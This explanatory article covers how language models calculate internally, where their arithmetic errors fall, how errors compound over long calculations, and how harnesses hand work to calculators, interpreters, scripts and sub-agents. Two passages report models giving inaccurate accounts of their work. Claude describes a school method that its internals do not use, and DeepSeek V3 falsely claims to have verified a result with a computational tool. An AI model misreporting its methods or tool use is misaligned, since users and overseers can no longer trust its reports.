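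In the smaller Llama 3 model, researchers found a neuron (a single unit of the network) that activates in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. It slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when, for instance, the first number is even or a number falls within a certain range. If the answer is 158, no single rule picks it out, but many rules together give it the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule.

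They then switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. This is good evidence that the model uses the rules and has several for each problem. The model had more rules for the problems it got wrong, but together they gave less support to the correct answer.

A method like this can work for numbers below 1,000 without giving the model a way to handle longer ones. Nikankin and colleagues point out, however, that models with single-digit tokens may work differently. Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn something closer to the school method. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an accurate network for five-digit addition and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger network,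 which came to use the same components for both addition and subtraction.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another applies a learned rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be several units off without changing the answer, but if it is too far off, the tens digit will be wrong.

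When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, according to MIT Technology Review's account of the study. This explanation is common in its training data but doesn't match what the researchers found. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

Other work has found a similar split between size and exact digits in how models represent numbers. A 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, summarised in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), found that language models encode numbers partly as waves. Some components use slow waves to estimate how large an answer is, while others use fast waves to determine remainders. Nikankin and colleagues regard these waves as only part of the mechanism.

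Fast waves suit column arithmetic because the digits repeat every ten steps. On a circle with ten positions, moving 3 steps forward from 9 lands on 2, the last digit of 12. In the network of Bai and colleagues that succeeded at multiplication, the digits lie at the corners of a prism with two pentagonal ends, one for the even digits and one for the odd. The coordinates of each digit n include (−1)ⁿ, which separates even from odd, and cos(2πn/5) and sin(2πn/5), which repeat every five digits. The network that failed at multiplication showed no obvious pattern like this.

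### Where the errors fall

Apart from misalignment, the most common mistakes that Bie and colleagues could explain were "close carry" errors, in which the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Together, misalignment and close carries explain 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The prompt asked for just the answer, but some of these models can reason before they reply, so the results may include answers that the models worked out first.

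About a fifth of the columns in a random addition are close carries. Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each one wrong with the same probability p, regardless of the others, so its chance of solving a problem with n close carries is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, a model would solve 74% of additions with 15 close carries. The formula fits Google's Gemma 3 27B well, but several other models get the last close carry right more often than it predicts.

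Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such errors, called noisy quantisation, in *The Shape of Addition*. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, work out 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers each. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry, rather than working out a whole-number carry directly.

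The carry potential for a column is a tenth of the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, plus a hundredth of the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 168 + 274 + 457, the tens add up to 18 and the units to 19, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.8 + 0.19 = 1.99. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1 and the answer 899. An estimate 0.01 too high gives a carry of 2, and the model would start its answer with a 9. In 123 + 392 + 136, the potential for the hundreds is 1.51, so a small error wouldn't change the carry.

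If the errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, mistakes should be common when the potential is near a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, with a best-fit σ of about 0.05. With that value, the formula predicts a wrong carry about 42% of the time at a potential of 1.99 and almost never at 1.51. The formula accounts for about 80% of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80).

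The close carries that Bie and colleagues describe lie in the same region. When a column in an addition sums to 9, the potential for the next column is between 0.9 and 1, and when it sums to 10, the potential is between 1 and 1.1. The two studies support each other because one examined the answers of large commercial models and the other examined the internal states of a small open model.

Wen and colleagues pushed Qwen's internal state in the direction that corresponds to a larger carry, and the digit changed. States near a boundary needed a smaller push. They then used simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry potential from the state, and corrected digits that were inconsistent with them. This raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%, but repaired only 30% of the wrong digits. They take the results as confirmation that the model keeps the correct information even when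 its answer is wrong, though the low repair rate suggests that this is true for only some errors. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96%, so most errors come from the carry rather than from adding the digits in a column.

Multiplication errors don't follow the same pattern. Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 problems with factors of one to four digits. They fitted the formula from *The Shape of Addition* to Qwen3.5-2B's errors in multiplying two-digit numbers, and it fit worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74). The carry potential varies much more in multiplication and can reach 17 in a product of two two-digit numbers. The answers were still about the right size, with an average error of 1.1%.

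In the tens column, 92.7% of Qwen3.5-2B's 3,542 wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). Random errors would match about 44% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. The effect disappeared in the two highest columns, where the model more often missed by exactly 1. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. This would fit a representation like the prism, in which even and odd digits lie far apart, but the team has not yet examined the model's internal states.

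The effect may be limited to one family of models. It was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in a Llama and a Gemma model of similar size. The Llama and Gemma models got fewer than 30% of the problems right, so they may have been guessing too often for any pattern to appear. The spaced networks of Satariyan and colleagues made the opposite kind of error. Their remaining mistakes were almost always off by 1, which turns an even digit into an odd one or the reverse.

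## How reliably do models calculate when they write out the steps?

A model that writes out its partial products and carries no longer has to do the whole multiplication internally. Its chance of getting the right answer then depends on how often it gets a step wrong and how many steps the problem takes.

### The record in multiplication

In an interview for AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, reported that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, then new, struggled beyond nine digits. Deng still considered this limit a major flaw, because a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones. Normcore Tech's *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (2024) describes an experiment from that period in which GPT-4o was told to calculate a product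 and put the result after the words "Final Answer". The model could write out its steps but didn't have to.

By June 2026, some models could calculate products of this length correctly. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), which Anand updated that month, each model calculates seven products five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

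Anand calls this an informal check, and a perfect score on so few problems doesn't show that errors are rare. A model with an 8% chance of getting each answer wrong, independently of the others, would still score 35 out of 35 about one time in 20. Five tries at the same product are also weaker evidence than five different products. The hardest product uses the digits 1 to 9 in order and is a well-known curiosity, so some models may have memorised the answer.

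Anand doesn't say whether the models could use tools. The model names in the 2025 results show that Anand reached many of them through programming interfaces, where a model normally has only the tools the caller supplies. A hidden calculator is therefore unlikely but possible.

No model was marked correct on the nine-digit multiplication in 2025, but this may be partly because the answer key was wrong. Anand computed the key in JavaScript, which rounded the 18-digit product, so an exact answer may have been marked wrong. Anand has since corrected the key but has not rerun the older models, so it is unclear how much models have improved on this problem.

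Anand's post about the 2025 run, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, includes several written calculations of 1,234,567 × 8,901,234, which is 10,989,169,755,678. OpenAI's o3-mini-high split the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234, multiplied each part separately and got the right answer. The same model with less reasoning, o3-mini, started from 9,000,000 − 98,766 but then wrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. Every later step was correct, but this slip made the answer too small by 1,000 × 1,234,567.

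DeepSeek V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tried several methods and got a different total from each. Its final answer was about 174 million too high. Its output also included a claim to have checked the result with a "reliable computational tool". Anand regards this claim as a hallucination, so a statement in a model's output that it used a calculator does not prove that it did.

Another small test by Anand, *Emotion Prompts Don't Help. Reasoning Does*, compared prompts for multiplication. Asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points for numbers with four to seven digits. It didn't help with shorter numbers, and the models got almost nothing right with eight to ten digits, whatever the prompt. Each combination of prompt and model had only ten test cases.

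### When one step is too large

Writing out the steps helps only if the model can do each of them. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained six-layer networks to multiply by writing down partial products and adding them up. For 983 × 43, one network split the numbers into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3. It got all six partial products right, including the zeros, and then had to add them in a single step:

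36,000 + 2,700 + 3,200 + 240 + 120 + 9

The correct total is 42,269, but the network wrote 43,992. It added two numbers of up to three digits correctly 93% of the time. Kasliwal concludes that adding so many numbers at once is more than six layers can handle, and suggests adding them in pairs. The network would write 38,700 after the first addition, 41,900 after the second, and so on. Kasliwal has not tested this, and it may not be enough, because these sums have five digits and the network got none of 486 additions of four-digit numbers right.

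Smaller steps helped with division. One network learned from examples that subtract large, estimated multiples of the divisor, and got only one of 25 divisions right. Another network of the same design learned the school method, which finds one digit of the answer at a time, and got 14 right. Their training schedules also differed, but the second network had far less arithmetic training. On a larger test, it correctly solved 87% of divisions by a one-digit number and 9% of those by a two-digit number.

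### Average accuracy and the first mistake

A model with a high average score can still fail on an easy problem. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, therefore proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. Finding it means testing every problem of each size, starting with the smallest, until the model gets one wrong. For multiplication, Sato defines the size as the larger of the two factors. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, correctly answered all 15,876 products with factors up to 126 but failed on 127 × 82.

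| Task | Measure of size | Zero-error horizon | Mistake at the next size |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Multiply two numbers | Larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (correct: 10,414) |
| Decide whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s | Length of the string | 4 | Odd for 11000 |
| Decide whether parentheses balance | Length of the string | 10 | Yes for a string of 11 |
| Find the fewest colours for a network in which linked points must differ | Number of points | 4 | 3 colours where 2 are enough |

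The mistake with parentheses is especially basic, because balanced parentheses come in pairs and 11 is an odd number.

Sato gave GPT-5.2 no tools and, for multiplication, told it to answer with only the integer. The software always chose the most likely token, so each problem had one repeatable answer. These horizons measure what the model can do when it answers immediately, whereas Anand's test let models write out a long calculation. Reasoning first doesn't remove every failure. In January 2026, Sato gave the parentheses problem to GPT-5.2-Thinking, the reasoning version, on the ChatGPT website. It also often answered incorrectly, though Sato doesn't report the error rate.

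Models with the same average accuracy can have different zero-error horizons. Two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their zero-error horizons were 33 and 42. Of the larger model's 141 wrong answers, 127 were off by a multiple of ten no greater than 100. These answers end in the correct digit and are about the right size, so a user could easily miss the mistake.

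A single error among thousands of problems can determine the zero-error horizon, which makes it unstable. When Sato reworded the prompt, the smaller Qwen model reached 46 and the larger one only 40, reversing their order. The measure is more useful as a warning than for ranking models, and it does not show how often a model fails beyond the horizon.

### How errors add up

A long calculation is only as good as its worst step, unless the model notices and corrects its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the simplest case, in which the model never corrects itself and gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. It then gets H steps right in a row with probability pᴴ. If s is the success rate that a user requires, the longest calculation that meets it has pᴴ = s, and taking logarithms gives

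H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

An improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step lets a model complete ten times as many steps. This improvement would barely show on a test of single steps, and Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests can make progress seem slower than it is. For the length of task that models can complete to keep doubling, the error rate per step only has to halve each time. The table also shows that a model with 99.9% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 693 steps, but a user who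 wants a 99% chance of success can give it only ten.

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that they write one token at a time). The formula implies that a model will fail if the task is long enough, but how long depends heavily on the error rate.

Compounding errors could also explain o1's trouble with long products. The school method takes 81 single-digit multiplications for two nine-digit numbers and 100 for two ten-digit numbers. If a model got 99% of these right and made no mistakes in the additions, it would get 44% of the nine-digit products right and 37% of the ten-digit ones. A model that had learned the method could therefore still do worse as the numbers got longer. Deng's explanation, that models fail to generalise to longer numbers than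 they have learned from, would be more convincing if accuracy collapsed at a particular length.

### Does each step stay equally reliable?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task they designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter English words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The team first had Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models give each total without reasoning.

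All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models then stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. According to the formula, that means an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of constant accuracy was wrong.

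One possible reason is that the text was getting longer. Another is that the model's earlier mistakes, still in the context window, made new ones more likely. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did have an effect. The largest models, however, stayed almost perfect.

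When the researchers put more errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict how a text continues, since a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Asking a model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

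Qwen3 models that reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gives two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models focus more on completing the task correctly and less on continuing a pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn independently. The paper's conference abstract makes the more cautious claim that reasoning models self-condition less, meaning that their own earlier errors are less likely to lead to new ones.

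The experiment changed only the answers from earlier turns, so it doesn't show how well a model recovers from a mistake within its current chain of thought, such as o3-mini's missing 1,000.

The researchers also tested how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models they tried, such as DeepSeek V3, managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model based on V3, managed more than 100. The table gives the results for four commercial reasoning models from 2025 and the error rate the formula implies for each.

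| Model | Numbers added at 80% accuracy or better | Implied errors per step |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, yet GPT-5 could add 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The implied error rates are only a rough guide, because a reasoning model can notice and correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a sum doesn't have to be worked out in order, so a task in which each step depends on the last could be harder. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, including a simulated online shop. Good results with the dictionary don't guarantee success in real work, where a model has to choose among many actions.

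### Everyday calculations in 2025

Practical questions also require a model to choose the right formula and interpret the wording. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (October 2025), Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues gave five chatbots 500 such questions on subjects including loans, health and physics. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators, and the team took the correct answers from the company's own calculators. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%.

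About a third of the wrong answers were calculation errors, and slightly more were rounding or precision errors. Each kind affected roughly 15% of all answers. One question was how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Gemini and Grok gave the correct answer, $53,892.27, but ChatGPT's answer was $16.38 too high and Claude's was about $14 too high.

The scores probably understate how often the answers would have been good enough. The researchers left out the easiest questions and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the calculator's displayed result. For example, Gemini got no credit for a body mass index of 31.8 because it should have rounded 31.874 up to 31.9.

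Some questions also had more than one reasonable answer. One asked how much a person would have at retirement after 32 years, starting with $40,000, saving $500 a month and earning 7% a year. The calculator gave $1,009,919.76 and Grok $1,056,211.38. Grok's total is correct to the cent if the person pays in each year's $6,000 at the start of the year, while the calculator's assumes payment at the end. Neither matches monthly saving exactly. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to an error in calculating 40,000 × 1.07³², but that error amounts to only about $48.

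The researchers used the companies' own chat interfaces, where some chatbots can run code, and they don't report whether any did. The results therefore show how reliable the chatbots of late 2025 were for their users, but not how well the models could calculate without tools.

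## How does a model hand part of a task to a program?

Ordinary software does arithmetic exactly and with very little computation. A model that can use it no longer has to get dozens of multiplications and carries right, but it still has to recognise when to calculate, write a request that the program accepts and use the result correctly.

### One calculation, step by step

Suppose a user asks what $1,000 will be worth after 23 years at 3.7% interest a year. The harness includes a code interpreter, a tool that runs code the model writes and returns the output. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks a tool call like this into five steps.

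The harness first sends the model the question and a list of available tools. Each entry names a tool, describes what it does and lists its inputs. The model receives the list as text, in a format it learned in training, so the list takes up part of the context window.

The model then writes a request instead of an answer. The request names the tool and supplies the input, in this case the Python code `1000*1.037**23`, where `**` means "to the power of". The model stops generating text, and the harness reads the request and runs the code. Because the model cannot run anything itself, the harness can also refuse the request or ask the user for permission first.

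The interpreter returns 2306.28 after rounding. The harness adds this number to the context, labelled with the request it belongs to, and runs the model again. The model processes the result like any other text and generates the answer that the money will grow to about $2,306. It could also generate another request, and the cycle can repeat as often as the task requires.

The interpreter will almost certainly calculate correctly, but it calculates whatever the model has written.

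| Code in the request | What the code means | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| `1000*1.037**23` | 3.7% a year for 23 years | 2,306.28 |
| `1000*1.037**22` | One year too few | 2,223.99 |
| `1000*(1+0.037*23)` | No interest on earlier interest | 1,851.00 |
| `1000*(1+0.037/12)**276` | Interest added every month | 2,338.92 |
| `1000*1.37**23` | 37% a year | about 1.4 million |
| `1000*1.037^23` | Not valid in Python | error message |

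A result of 1.4 million should look suspicious to the model or the user, but $2,224 looks as plausible as the right answer. Monthly interest might be what the user meant, since the question doesn't specify. The error message is the least harmful of these outcomes, because the model can read it and correct the code. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference in small models trained to solve mathematics problems with an interpreter. Code that ran but contained a logical mistake could make the models do worse. When code failed to run, the model sometimes still reached a correct solution, because the failure led it to revise its reasoning.

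The harness can also miss a request. Some harnesses run code only when the model writes a particular marker after it. If the model leaves out the marker, the code never runs, and the model keeps writing and may make up a result, since a plausible number is a likely continuation. To avoid this, the researchers had their harness run any complete block of code as soon as it appeared.

Developers can prevent some mistakes by checking the format of a request. In OpenAI's strict mode, a request always has the fields and types specified in the tool's definition. This doesn't make the values correct, and a request for 22 years would pass. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to ask the model for any value their own code already has. For example, if a customer has selected an order, the refund tool shouldn't require the model to supply the order number.

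The model may also choose the wrong tool or none. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) lists wrong tools and wrong inputs as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as one for notifying a user and another for notifying a channel. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the model decides whether running code would help. If it wrongly decides that it can do the arithmetic without code, it won't ask to run any. OpenAI lets developers force a tool call, but this helps only if they know in advance that a question needs one.

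### How the method developed

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described an early design from the Israeli company AI21 Labs in which a separate small neural network, the router, sent each input to an "expert", such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or another language model. If none of the specialised experts suited the input, the router passed it to a general language model. Developers could add an expert without retraining the others, but they had to retrain the router.

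Karpas and colleagues expected language models to improve at arithmetic but never to become as dependable as a pocket calculator from the 1970s. The hard part for their system was turning a question in words into numbers and an operation for a calculator. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to do this using only problems with one-digit numbers, then tested it on longer numbers. It solved every addition with up to nine digits and at least 98% of the multiplications at each length. Without a calculator, GPT-3 had solved 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones.

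With the calculator, the length of the numbers no longer affected accuracy. Every remaining error came from passing the wrong numbers or operation to the calculator, and some changes in wording caused many such errors. A model trained on problems written in digits got only 16% right when the numbers appeared as words, as in "twenty seven plus thirteen", while one trained on words got 99% right on digits. A model trained only on addition got 48% right on division.

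Later in 2022, *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used neither a router nor any training. The researchers showed Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a few example problems with solutions written as short programs. One problem is to find how much money Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies the number of bagels by the price, and subtracts the result from 23. Codex then wrote a similar program for each new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it once to get the answer.

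The MRKL experiments covered calculations with one or two operations, whereas a program can express a whole solution, including loops and conditions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model using PAL solved 72.0%, and the same model using a written chain of thought solved 65.6%. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits. The scores fell to 61.2% with PAL and 23.1% with chain of thought (the paper's text gives 20.1% for the latter).

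To find out why the chain of thought did so much worse, the researchers compared its output on the small-number and large-number versions of 25 problems. In 16 of them, the reasoning was nearly the same in both versions, so the model had mostly understood the problem and then calculated badly. Large numbers are no harder for Python, so PAL's smaller loss must mean either that Codex wrote worse programs for these problems or that the new numbers made some of the questions confusing.

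PAL wrote a program for every problem, even when it didn't need one, and never saw the program's output, so it couldn't react to a strange result. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to teach a model when to call a tool in the middle of a text. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. People wrote a handful of examples for each tool. The model then added possible calls to a large collection of ordinary text, and the researchers' software ran them all and kept those that helped the model predict what came next.

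Prediction is measurable because the text already contains the right continuation. The loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so an unexpected token has a high loss. Schick and colleagues took a weighted average of this loss over the next five tokens, with weights falling from 1/3 for the first to 1/15 for the fifth. They kept a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

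Here τ is the threshold, and L⁺ is the loss when the model has both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but not its result. Without the second of these, a call could get credit for a hint in its own wording, even if the tool's result added nothing.

In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a call that divides 400 by 1400 could be inserted just before the 29. If the model gives the 29 a probability of 2% without the result and 60% with it, the loss for that token falls from 3.91 to 0.51. At a weight of 1/3, that drop lowers the weighted average loss by about 1.13, enough to pass a threshold of 1 if nothing else changes.

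The rule rewards calls that improve prediction, but these are not always useful. In one text, a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" returned an irrelevant passage about a hit single but lowered the loss by 0.92. A calendar call that the researchers judged useful lowered it by only 0.33. Useful calculations were also rare in ordinary text, so more than a million documents produced only a few thousand good examples for the calculator.

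The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls inserted. When the resulting model, Toolformer, wrote a request followed by an arrow, the software paused the model, ran the tool and added the result after the arrow.

| Model | Correct on ASDiv word problems |
|---|---:|
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on the same text without calls | 9.6% |
| Toolformer with calls switched off | 14.8% |
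| Toolformer with calls | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, about 25 times as large | 14.0% |

Seeing worked calculations in training improved the score by about 5 percentage points, and access to the calculator added nearly 26 more.

Toolformer was not as good at deciding when to make a call. A model normally writes its most likely token, but Schick and colleagues let Toolformer start a call whenever the token for doing so was among its ten most likely. On one set of general-knowledge questions, this raised its tool use from 8.5% of questions to all of them, and its share of correct answers from 19.3% to 26.3%. The researchers also allowed only one call per question, and the training data contained no examples in which one tool's result became another tool's input. Toolformer therefore could not look up today's date and then search for who held an office on that date.

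Later systems let a model write code, read the output and write more code. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* describes this loop with three formulas:

cₜ = f(q, hₜ)

rₜ = I(cₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ∪ cₜ ∪ rₜ

The model f writes code cₜ based on the question q and everything written so far, hₜ. The interpreter I returns the result rₜ, and the harness adds the code and result to the text for the next round. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, trace this approach back to PAL and describe how developers now train models to use it, first with example solutions and then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. In the first stage, the training program ignores the interpreter's output when it adjusts the weights, so that the model learns to write code and not to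 predict its results.

### A common format for tools

In the simplest arrangement, developers write a separate connection between each harness and each service, which could mean a thousand connections for ten harnesses and a hundred services. With a shared standard, each harness and each service needs only one connection, for a total of 110. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is an open standard for these connections, and developers download its main software packages almost half a billion times a month. An MCP request to search for otters contains the type of request (a tool call), the name of the tool ("search") and the input ("otters").

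The version of the Model Context Protocol released in July 2026 no longer relies on a continuing session between harness and service. Each request contains the information needed to process it, so a company can run many copies of its service and any of them can answer. If a tool has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it can return a handle, an identifying code that the model includes in later requests. The protocol's developers found that this worked better than keeping the information hidden in the connection, because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another. But the model has to copy the handle correctly, and if the harness removes it from the context to save space, the model can no longer refer to the basket.

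Easy connections also lead to long lists of tools. In an example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything. Anthropic's remedy is a search tool. The only tools loaded at the start are this one, which takes about 500 tokens, and any others that the developer always wants available. When the model needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions, and the harness loads the full definitions of the few that match. For a collection of more than 50 tools, this reduced the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

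In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, the search also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. A shorter list probably makes the right tool easier to choose, and OpenAI likewise suggests starting with fewer than 20 functions. But the model may have no information about a tool until a search finds it. A search could miss a tool for looking up customers' orders if its only description is "Execute order query".

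### Code that makes the calls

Tool results can fill the context even faster than tool definitions. In Anthropic's example, a manager wants to know which of 20 employees have exceeded their travel budget. If the model calls the tools directly, it requests each person's expenses separately and receives 50 to 100 items each time. It then has to add up as many as 2,000 amounts from the text in its context, a task that language models do unreliably.

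Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes an alternative in which the model writes one Python script for the whole job. The script runs in an isolated environment and can call the other tools as functions. At each call, it pauses until the harness supplies the result, which goes to the script rather than into the model's context. The script adds up the expenses, compares each total with the limit and prints the names of people who exceeded it, and the model reads only this output.

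In Anthropic's own tests on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, this method reduced billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. Scores also stayed the same on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, but costs rose by about 8%. A model on that benchmark usually makes one or two calls at a time and needs to read each result before deciding what to do next, so a script has few calls to combine.

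The method can also hide information that would have revealed a mistake. Anthropic's published script for the travel example adds up every expense it receives and compares the total with the travel limit. If the records also included a laptop, the script would count it as travel. A model could detect this error from the individual items, but not from the name, total and limit that the script returns.

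OpenAI offers a similar feature, which runs programs in JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, each program starts in a fresh environment and can reach other systems only through the tools in the request. OpenAI recommends direct tool calls when each result should influence the model's next decision, when an action needs approval, or when the answer has to preserve citations. For instance, a program that reduces ten web pages to a table of figures may leave out which page each figure came from.

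Scripts also bypass some safeguards. Anthropic's version doesn't support strict checking of request formats. Anthropic also warns that tool results can contain code from outside sources, which could do harm if the script or its environment ran it.

### Another model as the tool

The program that receives a request can be a language model. The MRKL design already allowed this, and Toolformer's question-answering and translation tools were both language models. Karpas and colleagues saw this as easier than calling a calculator, because a second language model can read the request in ordinary words, so the router doesn't have to extract exact numbers and operations from the text.

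A harness can also let the model delegate a subtask to another instance of itself. The first instance writes a description of the subtask, and the harness starts a second instance with little else in its context window. The second instance can call tools, read documents and make failed attempts without adding any of this to the first one's context, because the harness returns only its final message. For example, the second instance might search a folder of contracts containing 150,000 tokens for termination clauses and return a 500-token answer, which leaves the first instance almost all of its context window for the rest of the job. The first instance could also give several folders to different instances that work at the same time, although together they may process more tokens.

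Information can get lost in both directions. If the user mentioned earlier that only contracts signed after 2024 matter, the second instance will have that information only if the first includes it in its description. The second instance may also leave out something that seemed irrelevant to its subtask, such as a contract with a missing signature. Unlike a script, it can detect and report an unexpected problem, but it can also misread a clause. A calculator's answer to a correct request is nearly always right, so the calling model can use it without checking. To check another instance's summary, the calling model would have to read at least some of the contracts.

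## What can a model do with tools that it cannot do without them?

A calculator prevents mistakes in sums that a model could have worked out in writing. A code interpreter may also let a model use methods that it could never carry out in writing, such as checking every number up to a million. Lin and Xu (2025) argue this formally in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* and test it on competition mathematics.

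### Which solutions are within reach?

A model's support for a problem is the set of texts that it has some chance of writing in response. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so if the model has no chance of writing a correct solution, training never has one to reward. A 2025 paper by Fang Wu and colleagues calls this limit the "invisible leash". In practice, a language model gives almost every token some tiny probability, so nearly every text is in its support. Lin and Xu therefore count only texts with a probability of at least ε, a set known as the empirical support.

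Their proof imagines a solution that needs one value of a random function. The value consists of m binary digits that follow no pattern, though the function always returns the same digits for the same input. A model with a tool for this function can request the value, while the same model without the tool has to guess it. If y is the whole solution, then

p_text(y) = p_tool(y) × 2⁻ᵐ

For 256 digits, the last factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. So for a suitable ε, y is inside the empirical support with the tool and outside it without the tool. In theory, the model loses nothing by having the tool, because it doesn't have to use it.

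The proof depends on a function that nobody can compute by reasoning. Arithmetic is different, because a model can follow its rules in writing. Web search is more like that function, since a model can't work out yesterday's football results by reasoning.

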